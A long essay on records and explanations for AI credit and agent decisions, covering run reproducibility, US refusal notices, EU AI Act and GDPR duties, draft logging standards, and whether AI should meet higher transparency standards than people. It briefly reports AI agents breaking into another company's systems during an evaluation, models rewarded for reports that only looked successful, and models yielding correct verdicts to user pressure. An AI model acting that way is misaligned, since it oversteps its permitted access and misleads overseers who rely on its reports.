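| The applicant's data and the results from tools, as the model received them | The bank's current data may include later corrections |
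| The temperature and the seed | They determine the random choices |
| The software, and the type and number of processors | They can change the rounding |

The last row is the easiest to overlook. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the processors, or the batch size, could noticeably change a model's responses. Models that reason at length were especially sensitive, because a tiny rounding difference near the start could lead to a different line of reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab's method removes the effect of batch size, but its results can still differ between processor types and software versions.

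An investigator doesn't always need to repeat a run exactly. If she has the parameters and the input but only newer processors, she can compare how often the model refuses the application when the income is irregular and when it is regular. This comparison won't settle what happened in the original run.

The parameters are the hardest thing for many deployers to preserve. A bank that uses a developer's model over the internet never receives them, so it depends on the developer to keep the old version and allow access to it. The bank could ask for this in its contract. Otherwise it can run the most important tests while the model is still available. For each refusal in a sample, it might store 20 repeated explanations and the model's decisions on a few altered versions of the application. The bank would still have these results after the model was withdrawn, but they would cover only the applicants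 and changes it had included. If an applicant outside the sample later claimed that her college had counted against her, the bank could not rerun her application with a different college.

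## Standard forms for records and explanations

Even if every bank's explanations were perfectly stable, a regulator could not compare refusals at two banks unless both described them in the same way. Suppose two invented banks each refuse an applicant, and the two applicants have identical finances. At least six things have to match before anyone can tell from the files whether the banks treated them alike:

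| What has to match | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Fields | One bank records the version of its model and the other doesn't |
| Vocabulary | One writes "irregular income" and the other "unstable earnings", which may or may not mean the same thing |
| Level of detail | One writes "payment history" and the other "two payments over 60 days late" |
| Reference case | One compares the applicant with an ideal customer and the other with somebody it narrowly approved |
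| Timing | One picks its reasons on the day of the refusal and the other after a complaint |
| Writer | Software fills in the reasons at one bank, and an employee fills them in from memory at the other |

Engineers also lack a shared vocabulary. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of AI agents in power grids, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. It found much the same gaps in all four fields, including a lack of standard tests, but engineers in each field used their own terms for them.

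American lenders have explained credit refusals in a partly standardised way since the 1970s, so credit is a good example of what a standard form can do.

### The American refusal notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give a refused applicant the specific and principal reasons for the refusal. According to the regulation's official commentary, these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator in this field, quotes this requirement in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023).

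A lender can send the reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. For the second option, the CFPB's *Sample Form C-5* (2022) notifies the applicant that she has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer.

The best-known model notice is Form C-1, in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. It has spaces for the date, the applicant's name and address, the credit requested and what the lender did. Below these is a checklist of reasons, including "length of residence", "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "other", with room for an explanation. Lenders may use the form or design their own. The regulation doesn't fix the number of reasons, but the CFPB's official interpretation suggests that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

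A lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. But it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a trade association's guide, quotes the official example, in which a notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people would guess correctly that the period was too short, but if the notice said "number of bank accounts", an applicant might not know whether she had too many or too few.

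The Fair Credit Reporting Act can require a second list. A lender that relied on a credit score has to disclose it, along with the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. These factors may differ from the reasons for the refusal. For example, the score might be low because of late payments, while the lender refused the loan because the applicant had just changed jobs. According to the official commentary, the factors behind the score therefore can't replace the reasons for the refusal.

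### How a checklist helps and how it misleads

A checklist makes it possible to count reasons. Suppose two lenders each refuse 1,000 people, and one ticks "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" 600 times while the other ticks it 200 times. A regulator can quickly see the difference and ask about it. If both lenders wrote their reasons in their own words, someone would have to read 2,000 letters and decide which phrases meant the same thing.

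A count of the reasons ticked on a form is accurate only if staff tick the right ones. If a lender's real reason is missing from the list, its staff may tick whatever comes closest. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that employees at Earnest did this. The commentary on Form C-1 expressly prohibits the practice and requires the lender to change the form or use "other" instead.

The CFPB's circular describes a model that refuses someone credit because of her profession. Since some professions pay badly or irregularly, the lender might treat this as a reason related to income and tick "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The CFPB said this would probably break the law. It would also mislead the applicant. A musician, for example, might apply for a smaller loan or find proof of a higher income, and be refused again because of her profession.

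Broad terms can mislead customers as much as wrong ones, because customers are unlikely to guess the actual reason from them. The CFPB thought that "purchasing history" would probably be too vague if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, and that the lender should name something like the type of shop or the goods. Its circular cites a 2008 case in which the Federal Trade Commission accused a credit company of reducing customers' limits partly because they had used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

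Accuracy and comparability therefore conflict. A lender with an unusual model often has to use "other", and a regulator can't count explanations that are all different. One solution is to record each reason twice, as a category from a fixed list and as the exact factor in the lender's model. The musician's file would then contain "employment" for the regulator to count and "profession: musician" for the applicant to read. The lender could still choose the wrong category, but anyone who saw both entries might notice.

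### Which American guidance still applies

The statute and Regulation B are in force. A copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules, still contained the sample forms when the site last checked it on 24 August 2026.

On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars that had applied these rules to AI, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, the ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported. Circular 2023-03 contained the examples about professions and shopping.

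The duty still applies because the withdrawn circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements on lenders. Both key rules, on accurate reasons and on ticking the closest factor, come from the regulation's official commentary. But lenders and applicants no longer have the regulator's view of how those rules apply to opaque models, which matters most in doubtful cases like the musician's. Courts may still find the circulars' reasoning persuasive, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has published advice for lawyers on using them in court.

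Liput (2026) writes in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the CFPB issued a "Circular 2026-03" on complex algorithms in May 2026. The number may be an error for 2022-03, a May 2022 CFPB circular that made the same points, so a lender should check the citation before relying on it.

Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the CFPB removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral rule that disadvantaged a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programmes. These changes do not alter the refusal notice, but an applicant who learns from it that her college's default rate counted against her can no longer cite Regulation B to argue that the lender's rule is unlawful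 because of its effect on a protected group.

### What European law requires

The European Union has separate rules on logs and on explanations. The AI Act of 2024 covers both for "high-risk" systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right to information about automated decisions since 2018.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires | What it leaves open |
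|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Developer | A system that can log events automatically throughout its lifetime | The fields in each entry, for most systems |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Developer | Keeping the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months | How much longer is suitable |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Keeping the logs under its control for the same minimum period | How to match them with the developer's logs |
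| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | A clear and meaningful explanation, on request, of the system's part in a decision and the decision's main elements | How many elements, in what terms and how soon |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever controls the personal data | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, its significance and its likely consequences | What makes information meaningful |

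Article 12 requires that a system be able to log events relevant to three purposes: spotting risks and major modifications, monitoring the product after its sale, and the deployer's own supervision. The Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act lists no such fields for credit scoring, so two banks could both comply with Article 12 and keep logs that nobody could compare.

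*Accountable AI* (Constantino, 2025) points out that the Act never defines accountability and that it divides the duties between developers and deployers. Articles 19 and 26 divide the logs in the same way. If a bank uses a developer's model over the internet, the developer may hold the entries about the model while the bank holds those about the applicant. Neither article requires the two companies to use a common reference number, so an investigator could receive two complete sets of logs and still be unable to match them.

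These logging duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026, as Zhao and colleagues explain in their account of Article 12. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as toys and lifts. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it concerns only Annex III systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the rules defining those systems apply. An ordinary agent that emails documents may not be high-risk, because that depends on its use.

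Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR mainly concerns decisions that software makes alone, while Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU extended the GDPR provision to a credit agency's score when a lender relies heavily on it, even if the lender makes the final decision. Article 86 is narrower in other ways. It applies only to AI systems listed in Annex III, and only to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also applies only where EU law does not already give them the same right to an explanation.

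### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In February 2025 the Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" under the GDPR must contain, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because, according to the agency's automated assessment, she was not creditworthy enough. She asked the agency how it had used her data.

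The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

Agencies often object that such explanations would reveal trade secrets, but the court did not accept this as a general excuse. An agency that raises the objection must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The customer therefore receives a short explanation, while the authority or court may read the formula.

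Under the ruling, a complete account can fail because its reader can't understand it, but the ruling doesn't specify which changes the agency has to mention. The hypothetical lender could tell its refused applicant that a higher income would have led to approval, or that one fewer missed payment would have, and it could choose the less useful statement.

European and American law also lead to different kinds of explanation. An American notice names the main factors and need not say what would have changed the result. The Court of Justice would accept an account of what would have changed the result, without a ranking of factors. A bank using the same model on both continents could tell an American applicant that missed payments were the main reason for refusal, and tell a European applicant that a higher income would have led to approval. Both accounts would be true, but a researcher comparing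 them would find an apparent disagreement caused by the difference in law.

### Draft standards for logs and documentation

The fields that Article 12 omits will probably come from technical standards. The final draft of ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on logging, reached the voting stage on 28 August 2026, according to Zhao and colleagues. A European standard on the same subject, prEN 18229-1, was "under approval" at the end of September. The European one could matter more because, under the AI Act, a system is presumed to comply with a requirement if it meets a European standard that the EU has officially listed for it. Zhao and colleagues had no access to either text, so they compared public drafts.

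The draft *AI Identity Management System* (AIMS) describes how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission to act. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules. AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records. Under the draft, a click in the agent's own window counts as authorisation only if there is also a formal grant of permission. Each deployer writes its own policy and compliance criteria. The September 2026 version is work in progress and creates no legal duty.

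The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two relevant drafts in the summer of 2026, but neither is a standard for logs. NIST AI 300-1 contains templates for public documents about datasets and models. It leaves documents about whole systems to later work, so its templates have no field for an agent's tools or its approval step. NIST AI 200-2 is a framework for evaluating AI systems.

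The most detailed public list of what to log comes from the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under its auditability principle, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, while it works and afterwards. The developer should build the logging, and the deployer should adapt it to the agent's use and protect the logs. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the audit trail coherent.

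Take the email that the invented firm's agent sent to a press office. These documents would produce quite different records of it:

| Document | What the firm would record about the email | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Events relevant to risks and monitoring, if the agent is high-risk | Named fields |
| IETF's AIMS draft | The action the agent requested, in a tamper-evident record that shows how it was authorised | The recipient and the attachment, which are not among the minimum fields |
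| OWASP's list of security risks for agents | The details of the request, such as the recipient | A complete format for the record |
| Singapore Consensus | The input, the tool, its parameters, the output, the outcome and the agent's reasoning | Standard field names and a second record that the agent does not write |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Nothing about this email, only facts about the model | The agent's tools and approval step |

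The gap in AIMS is surprising because it would take so little work to fill. Zhao and colleagues' sample entry for an email has only nine items: a reference number shared with the other logs, the agent's version, the user, the tool, the recipient, the hash of the attachment, the grant, the server that issued the grant, and the time. They propose adding such details to the minimum fields. They also want standards to cover versions of the approval step and to require each deployer to name an independent second writer for every important type of action.

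Bengio and colleagues conclude that regulators and standards bodies are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. They cite similar Chinese requirements and the OECD's principles. But the OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* requires only traceability "appropriate to the context", and the part of Article 12 that they quote covers automatic recording, not protection against tampering. Regulators and standards bodies so far agree mainly on the purpose of a log, and auditors can't compare logs until there is also agreement on which fields to record.

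Their list also mixes details that the agent's software can reliably record, such as which tool the agent used and with what parameters, with "reasoning traces", which include the plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Software can save only what the model wrote about those plans and influences, so a standard should label such entries as the model's stated reasons. Otherwise, auditors may trust them as much as the logged time of an email.

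### Uniform accounts and useful ones

A refused applicant wants to know what she can correct or contest. An engineer wants to know whether the model received the right data and calculated the score correctly. A court that suspects discrimination wants to know how the bank treated other people. No single text could serve all three well, because one short enough for the applicant to finish would leave out detail the court needs.

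A standard account can also hide what a reader needs when it is a single number. Zhao and colleagues give an example from a benchmark for detecting agents that have more permissions than their task requires. It has 1,187 configurations from six sources, and it scores each detection method from 0 to 1, with deductions for misses and false alarms. One set of rules scored 0.654 overall, but its scores on individual sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. On two of the six, it did slightly worse than a trivial method that flags every agent. A buyer comparing products would learn more from the score on the source that most resembles her own agents than from the overall score.

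A promising approach is to standardise the record and let the explanations differ. Bengio and colleagues describe a version of this for agents, with detailed logs for the operator and a simpler list of actions for the user. They attribute the list to a proposal by OpenAI and the logs to guidance from Google, which warns that logs can contain sensitive data and need their own protection. These are companies' descriptions of good practice rather than experiments, so they don't show whether users would read or understand the list.

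The invented lender can serve as a test. Suppose that its record of the refused applicant contains:

- the application number and the time
- the version of the model
- the inputs as the model received them (an income of 30 and two missed payments) and the document that each came from
- the score of 0.2 and the passing score of 0.6
- the reasons in the letter, with the reference applicant that the lender used to choose them
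- the person or program that wrote each entry.

The lender can write to the applicant that her two missed payments were the main reason, and ask her to get in touch if either is wrong. An engineer can run the same version on the same inputs, get 0.2 again, and then check the payslip. If the payslip shows an income of 40, the model worked properly and the error came earlier. A court can establish that the lender chose the reasons in the letter at the time, not after she complained. The three accounts come from the same entries, so a contradiction between them would be easy to find. Software could flag a letter that gave her employment as a reason, because employment is not among the inputs.

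However, the court can't detect discrimination from the record of one refusal. It needs the records of many applicants, and information about race or sex that the lender may never have collected. The record also doesn't show why the lender set the passing score at 0.6 or decided to count missed payments at all. Any record of those reasons would be in the company's minutes and emails.

A standard record also doesn't determine the explanation, because the main reason still depends on the choice of reference applicant. If each lender may choose its own reference, nobody will be able to compare their letters, even if the records are standard. The standard therefore also has to fix how lenders turn a record into a letter, including the reference, the number of reasons and the rule for ranking them. The American rules come closest to this, but they don't fix the reference.

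The applicant can check the letter against the record only if she may see the relevant entries, and the lender will not want to show her the whole model. An authority could compare the letter with the full record on her behalf, as in the Court of Justice's solution for trade secrets, but it would need the time to do so. Nobody will make the comparison for most refusals, so it would help if the lender had to run an automatic check on every letter and report how many failed. This check would catch a stated reason that was not among the model's inputs, but not an incorrect input.

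## Whether AI should be held to a higher standard than people

A rule requiring a lender to check every refusal letter against its records would hold an AI system to a higher standard than most employers set for their staff. Hardly anyone compares an underwriter's letters with a record of what she looked at. Some philosophers defend this difference, while others think it comes from an overly flattering view of how people decide.

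### A comparison from 2017

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended that AI systems should, for the time being, meet a similar standard of explanation to people. They summarised the differences in a short table:

| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | Can explain a decision afterwards | Reproducible, and free of social pressure |
| Weaknesses | May be inaccurate and unreliable, and feel social pressure | Need engineering in advance, a fixed list of terms and stored data |

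A person who makes a decision is assumed to remember enough to explain it later. A doctor who gave no reasons for a diagnosis, for example, can still supply them if the patient sues. An AI system keeps no record of a decision unless its designers built it to, and they must also choose in advance the terms in which it will explain itself.

Language models have changed most of the entries in this table. Like people, they can now answer questions afterwards, including ones nobody planned for. If a court asks whether an applicant's age mattered, a model will reply in seconds without relying on a fixed list of terms. But its reply, like a person's, may be false.

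A simple scoring formula gives the same result whenever it is run on the same inputs. A language model can give dozens of different answers to one question, even with random sampling switched off, unless the operator runs special software and keeps the exact version of the model.

The entry on social pressure has become the least accurate. Under American law, nobody can compel jurors to explain a verdict, partly because jurors who had to answer to the public might prefer popular verdicts to legally correct ones. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argued that AI systems don't need this protection. Language models face no pressure from neighbours or employers, but they often abandon correct verdicts when a user objects. A court could protect their accounts by having the software save a model's reasons before anyone challenges them.

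Engineering in advance is still necessary. A model can generate an account of a decision without any preparation, but nobody can check that account unless the software around the model logged the inputs and actions at the time.

### The double standard argument

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli and colleagues argued against demanding more transparency from AI than from people. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning as two premises and a conclusion:

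1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that they become more transparent.
3. It is therefore a mistake to demand this.

"Opaque" systems here are mainly large neural networks, whose calculations are too complicated for anyone to follow. For the first premise, Zerilli and colleagues rely on psychological evidence that people often give false reasons for their choices. They add that courts hide a good deal too. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may then search for precedents to support it, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's opinion of whether a witness was credible.

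Zerilli and colleagues begin their case for the second premise with the explanations people accept in ordinary life. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, her friends accept that reason without asking which neurons were active. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to explain behaviour: by physics, by design, or by beliefs and desires. He called the last the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues say that officials and judges have only ever had to explain themselves in this way, and that AI systems should provide something comparable.

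For example, a car insurer could write to a driver that her age and experience lowered her predicted risk of an accident and that her trips at night raised it. The letter could also say that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation, but they object to demanding that AI systems reveal their inner workings, especially where this would keep better systems out of use. In 2018, a committee of the British House of Lords said that no AI system should have a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could fully and satisfactorily explain its decisions, even if this delayed the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues say that the people who currently make such decisions could not meet that standard.

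In their view, the standard should depend on what is at stake, regardless of whether a person or a machine decides. The main exception they allow is if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. A stricter standard for AI would then probably be justified, because there would be little reason to use a system that was no better than a person.

The first premise is hard to establish. Zerilli and colleagues show that people's explanations are often bad and that useful explanations of AI systems exist, but not which are more accurate. Peters wrote in 2022 that he knew of no study comparing how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions. Mayne's team has since measured how well language models' explanations do this, but did not test people in the same way.

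### Whether stated reasons bind the person who gives them

Peters argues that the first premise is false in some cases, because giving a reason changes what people do next. If a recruiter says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience, her colleagues will expect her to reject similar candidates and criticise her if she doesn't. She therefore has a motive to make her later decisions match her explanation.

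In follow-ups to the experiments on switched choices, people who had explained why they preferred a face they had in fact rejected tended to choose that face when they saw the pair again. In another follow-up, by Strandberg and colleagues, participants rated a political statement and then received false feedback about their answer. Many defended the opposite of their original view, and the change was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

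Explanation programs such as LIME can't change the systems they describe. Peters imagines a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. It uses their ethnicity, but a separate program reports that it uses their age, because the two are correlated in the data. The report will stay wrong until a programmer notices. By contrast, a parole officer who gave age as her reason would tend to give age more weight in future.

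This comes too late to help the first prisoner, who still received a false reason. It may not help later prisoners much either, because the officer could start to consider age and still be influenced by ethnicity. The experiments are also a little worrying, because a false account changed what people wanted. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, which seems right for people who decide many similar cases in front of attentive colleagues.

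An AI agent that follows its own written plan looks like a counterexample. Peters was writing about explanation programs separate from the system that makes the decisions. A language model writes its own reasons, and they can influence what it does next. If an agent writes "I will refuse anyone with more than one missed payment" and then handles 50 applications in the same session, the rule may well affect all 50 decisions.

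The effect is weaker than that of a person's commitment, though, because models don't always follow the reasoning or plans they have written. The rule also disappears when the session ends, unless the software saves it, and no colleague will remember it and complain if the model breaks it.

An agent's stated reasons can constrain its later decisions to some extent, but only if somebody builds a system to enforce them. A bank could save each rule that its agent states, include it in the input for every later session, and use ordinary software to flag any decision that breaks it. To test whether the rule affects decisions, the bank could change the saved text and run the same applications again.

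### What institutions add

Peters discusses Maclure's view that institutions can make up for the limits of individuals. If they can, it would be fairer to compare an AI system with a court and its appeals process than with a single judge.

Zerilli and colleagues doubt that these checks work as well as people think. Appeals are restricted, and research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges and juries to a similar degree. Committees make their members justify themselves, but that doesn't guarantee good justifications. In a well-known 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier if she gave a reason, even when the reason was only that she had to make copies. Zerilli and colleagues acknowledge that a public committee differs from a photocopier queue.

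They also point out that a decision made by one person is less transparent than one made by a group, and that the same reasoning applies to a decision made by one machine. Institutions can add checks to an AI system too, including appeals to a person, but they have to do so deliberately. A bank that replaces an underwriter, her supervisor and an appeals panel with one model has removed the checks those people provided. Maclure's point is a good reason to make the bank replace those checks, which would give applicants the same protection as before rather than hold the model to a higher standard.

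### Unfamiliar ways of going wrong

Hill accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and disputes the second. He says AI systems may be no more opaque than people, but their hidden processes are different. Human thinking developed slowly and works in much the same way in everyone, so people know roughly what to expect. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals.

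His most dramatic example comes from writers such as Bostrom, who fear that an AI system could carry out an instruction in a catastrophic way, for example by turning the universe into paper clips. No human official would do this, however obscure her thinking. A more everyday example is discrimination. An auditor knows to check whether an underwriter treats foreign names differently. A model might penalise some combination of address and shopping habits that happens to pick out the same people, and nobody would know to look for it.

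Hill concludes that AI should be more transparent than people, but he doesn't regard this as a double standard. He would not trust humans with decisions either if new kinds of humans appeared as rapidly as new AI systems do and were as varied and unpredictable.

One reply is that people are less uniform than Hill suggests, since insurance underwriters priced the same cases differently. But the underwriters' mistakes were of a familiar kind. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation are evidence for Hill's view, because few human candidates would attack another company during a test.

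A better reply is that explanations may not solve the problem. Hill himself warns that an AI system's plausible reasons could disguise what it is really doing, in which case asking for more reasons would make the problem worse. His argument supports testing systems widely before use and monitoring their results afterwards more than it supports longer refusal letters.

### Technical faults and features without names

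*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends a higher standard in two kinds of situation. In the first, a technical fault causes a bad decision, as in the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, which killed 189 people. A system that automatically adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on a single sensor. The sensor sent a wrong signal, and the system pushed the nose down.

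Investigators needed an explanation of the design, because the most useful fact was that the designers had let one faulty sensor cause a disaster. An explanation in terms of beliefs and desires, such as that the system "believed" the aircraft's nose was too high and "decided" to lower it, omits that fact.

Günther and Kasirzadeh note that explanations of how the brain works can also matter when judging people. If somebody swears at strangers because of a neurological disorder, doctors explain this by the disorder and not by a wish to insult anyone. But for most human decisions, nobody can provide such an explanation. Engineers can usually find out much more about an algorithm, and they can change it. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that people are therefore more responsible for an algorithm's design than for one another's brains, and should by default demand more of algorithms.

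A defender of equal standards could accept nearly all of this. The rule "make every decision as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost" applies equally to people and machines, and requires more of machines only because more is feasible. The crash also shows what investigators need after a serious failure, but a refused loan applicant may not need the same information, and Zerilli and colleagues were mostly concerned with people like her.

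Günther and Kasirzadeh's other situation involves systems that work properly but use features for which people have no words. They imagine a neural network that receives the colours of 1,200 pixels and recognises whether a picture contains a dog. One of the features it relies on might be:

x₁⁷ × (1 ÷ x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

Here x₁, x₂, x₄ and x₅ are the values of four pixels. The network may be very accurate, but nobody can translate this feature into a belief such as "dogs have four legs". A counterfactual explanation, such as that the answer would have changed if the second pixel had been blue, might be correct for one picture but would not help anyone predict the answer for the next. A simpler model could approximate the feature in everyday terms, but nobody could check whether the approximation was faithful. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a system a proper black box and conclude that it can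 only be explained in technical terms.

People also rely on features they can't name. Most can recognise a friend's face without being able to say how. A technical explanation wouldn't help a loan applicant either, because they couldn't use the formula above. If a bank's model worked like this, the sensible response would be to demand, as Rudin does, a model with readable inputs instead.

Language models fall somewhere in between. Günther and Kasirzadeh follow Dennett in allowing talk of a system's "beliefs" only if it helps predict what the system will do. Mayne's experiments suggest that models' explanations help predict their behaviour, so by that test the explanations have some value, though much less than their fluency suggests.

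### What the applicant is owed

Another argument for a higher standard is based on respect for the person affected. An applicant who is refused a loan may feel that the bank owed her proper consideration, meaning that someone looked at her circumstances and responded to them. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* identifies a moral concern about decisions that have no explanation behind them. A loan officer who refuses an application can at least say what he thought of it. If nobody can explain a model's refusal, the applicant can't tell whether her circumstances affected the decision.

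Human decisions often fail this test. An employee who applies a fixed rule without reading the rest of the file has not considered the applicant either. A good explanation does not show that anyone did, as Earnest's alleged green card rule illustrates. A second look by someone with the authority to change the decision would help such an applicant, and a bank could offer that whether a person or a model made the first decision.

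*Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* answers a related objection, that an AI system can't justify a decision because it has no motives. It argues that only the quality of the justifying reasons matters, and that people's motives are hidden anyway. This is convincing if the question is whether the decision was right, but not if the question is how it was made.

### Cost, scale and incentives

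Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that explanations take time. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, so hospitals require this mainly of newly qualified doctors. Software can save an AI system's inputs and actions in every case at little extra cost, although somebody still has to pay for storage and for reading the logs. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention in a footnote that people also have a right to privacy, which protects them from intrusive forms of transparency. Constantly recording an underwriter's screen and conversations would be hard to justify, but recording a model is easier to defend, as long as the log protects the privacy of the applicants and employees who appear in it.

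Scale also matters, because a mistake by one system can affect more people than the same mistake by one person. Suppose a bank has 50 underwriters who each handle 200 applications a year, and one of them misreads a certain kind of payslip. Her mistake can affect at most 200 applicants a year. If one model handles all 10,000 applications and misreads the same kind of payslip, the mistake will affect every applicant who has one.

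When lenders use the same model, an applicant can also face the same error at each of them. Suppose each of three lenders has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing her. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three refuse her is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three use the same model and it repeats its mistake, the chance is 10%.

Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people's decisions, such as the rulings of a supreme court, also affect millions. They would apply the same strict standard to anybody with that much influence, because the stakes are higher. But their principle implies that the bank's model should meet a higher standard than any of the 50 underwriters it replaces, since it affects more people than each of them did. On the other hand, the bank can correct an error in the model for everyone at once, if someone finds it.

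Zerilli and colleagues also note that people risk dismissal or prison for their mistakes and algorithms don't. They argue that people need such threats only because they have motives that can lead them astray, whereas a machine has none. This argument was reasonable in 2019 but is less convincing for language models. Training may have rewarded some of them for reports that only looked successful, which has much the same effect as a bad incentive.

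### Why human decisions seem easier to understand

People may demand more from AI partly because they think they understand other people better than they do. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) tested this in three experiments with about 400 online participants each. Some participants read about a judge who assessed whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter who evaluated video interviews, or a radiologist who examined scans for a joint disease. Others read about an algorithm that did the same job.

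Half of the participants rated how well they understood the decision process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The other half first had to explain the process in detail and then gave their rating. The average ratings were:

| Decision | Person, no explanation first | Algorithm, no explanation first | Person, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
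| Job interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Medical scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Participants who had not yet tried to explain anything felt that they understood the judge much better than the algorithm. Those who had tried were less confident about both, with the average 2.13 points lower for the judge and 0.93 points lower for the algorithm.

Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that others do the same. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend, and told others that people find it very hard. This time all participants rated their confidence before and after explaining. Confidence fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm among those told the task was easy, and by 0.48 for the judge and 0.91 for the algorithm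 among those told it was hard. Participants' confidence in their own method also correlated more strongly with their confidence about the judge (0.76) than about the algorithm (0.48).

Another experiment produced a similar result by reminding people how they differed from the decision-maker. When participants had to explain, they normally lost twice as much confidence in their understanding of the radiologist as in their understanding of the algorithm. This was no longer the case if they had first described how they differed from the radiologist or the algorithm.

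These results explain why a double standard might feel natural, but they don't show that people and algorithms are equally opaque. The participants knew almost nothing about the actual judges, recruiters or software, and the experiments measured only how well participants thought they understood them. The results also don't affect the arguments from cost and scale, which don't depend on how well anyone thinks they understand a decision-maker.

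None of these participants rated a language model that explained itself in everyday words. People might well imagine themselves in its place, as they did with the judge, and become overconfident about it too. That would be a reason to test its explanations more.

### Separate standards for records, reasons and outcomes

Much of the disagreement comes from treating transparency as a single requirement. A regulator has to decide separately what a lender must record, what reasons it must give, and how good its decisions must be.

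The case for a higher standard is strongest for records. Recording an AI system is relatively cheap, intrudes less on anyone's privacy than recording an employee, and lets an investigator rerun the case. An agent's own report is not an adequate substitute. This argument holds even if AI is no less transparent than people. A lender could reasonably be required to log every input to its model even though it never logged what its underwriters read.

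It makes more sense to hold AI systems and people to the same standard for giving reasons. Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose that an AI system should be able to explain itself wherever the law would require a person to. A company then can't escape a duty by automating a decision, and it doesn't have to build explanations that nobody is entitled to. American law requires a judge to explain a criminal sentence but doesn't require a jury to explain its verdict, so the standard for people varies with the decision. A lender should send a refused loan applicant the same kind of letter whether an underwriter or a model turned her down. The lender could still have to check a model's reasons more strictly than an underwriter's, because it can rerun the model with one fact changed.

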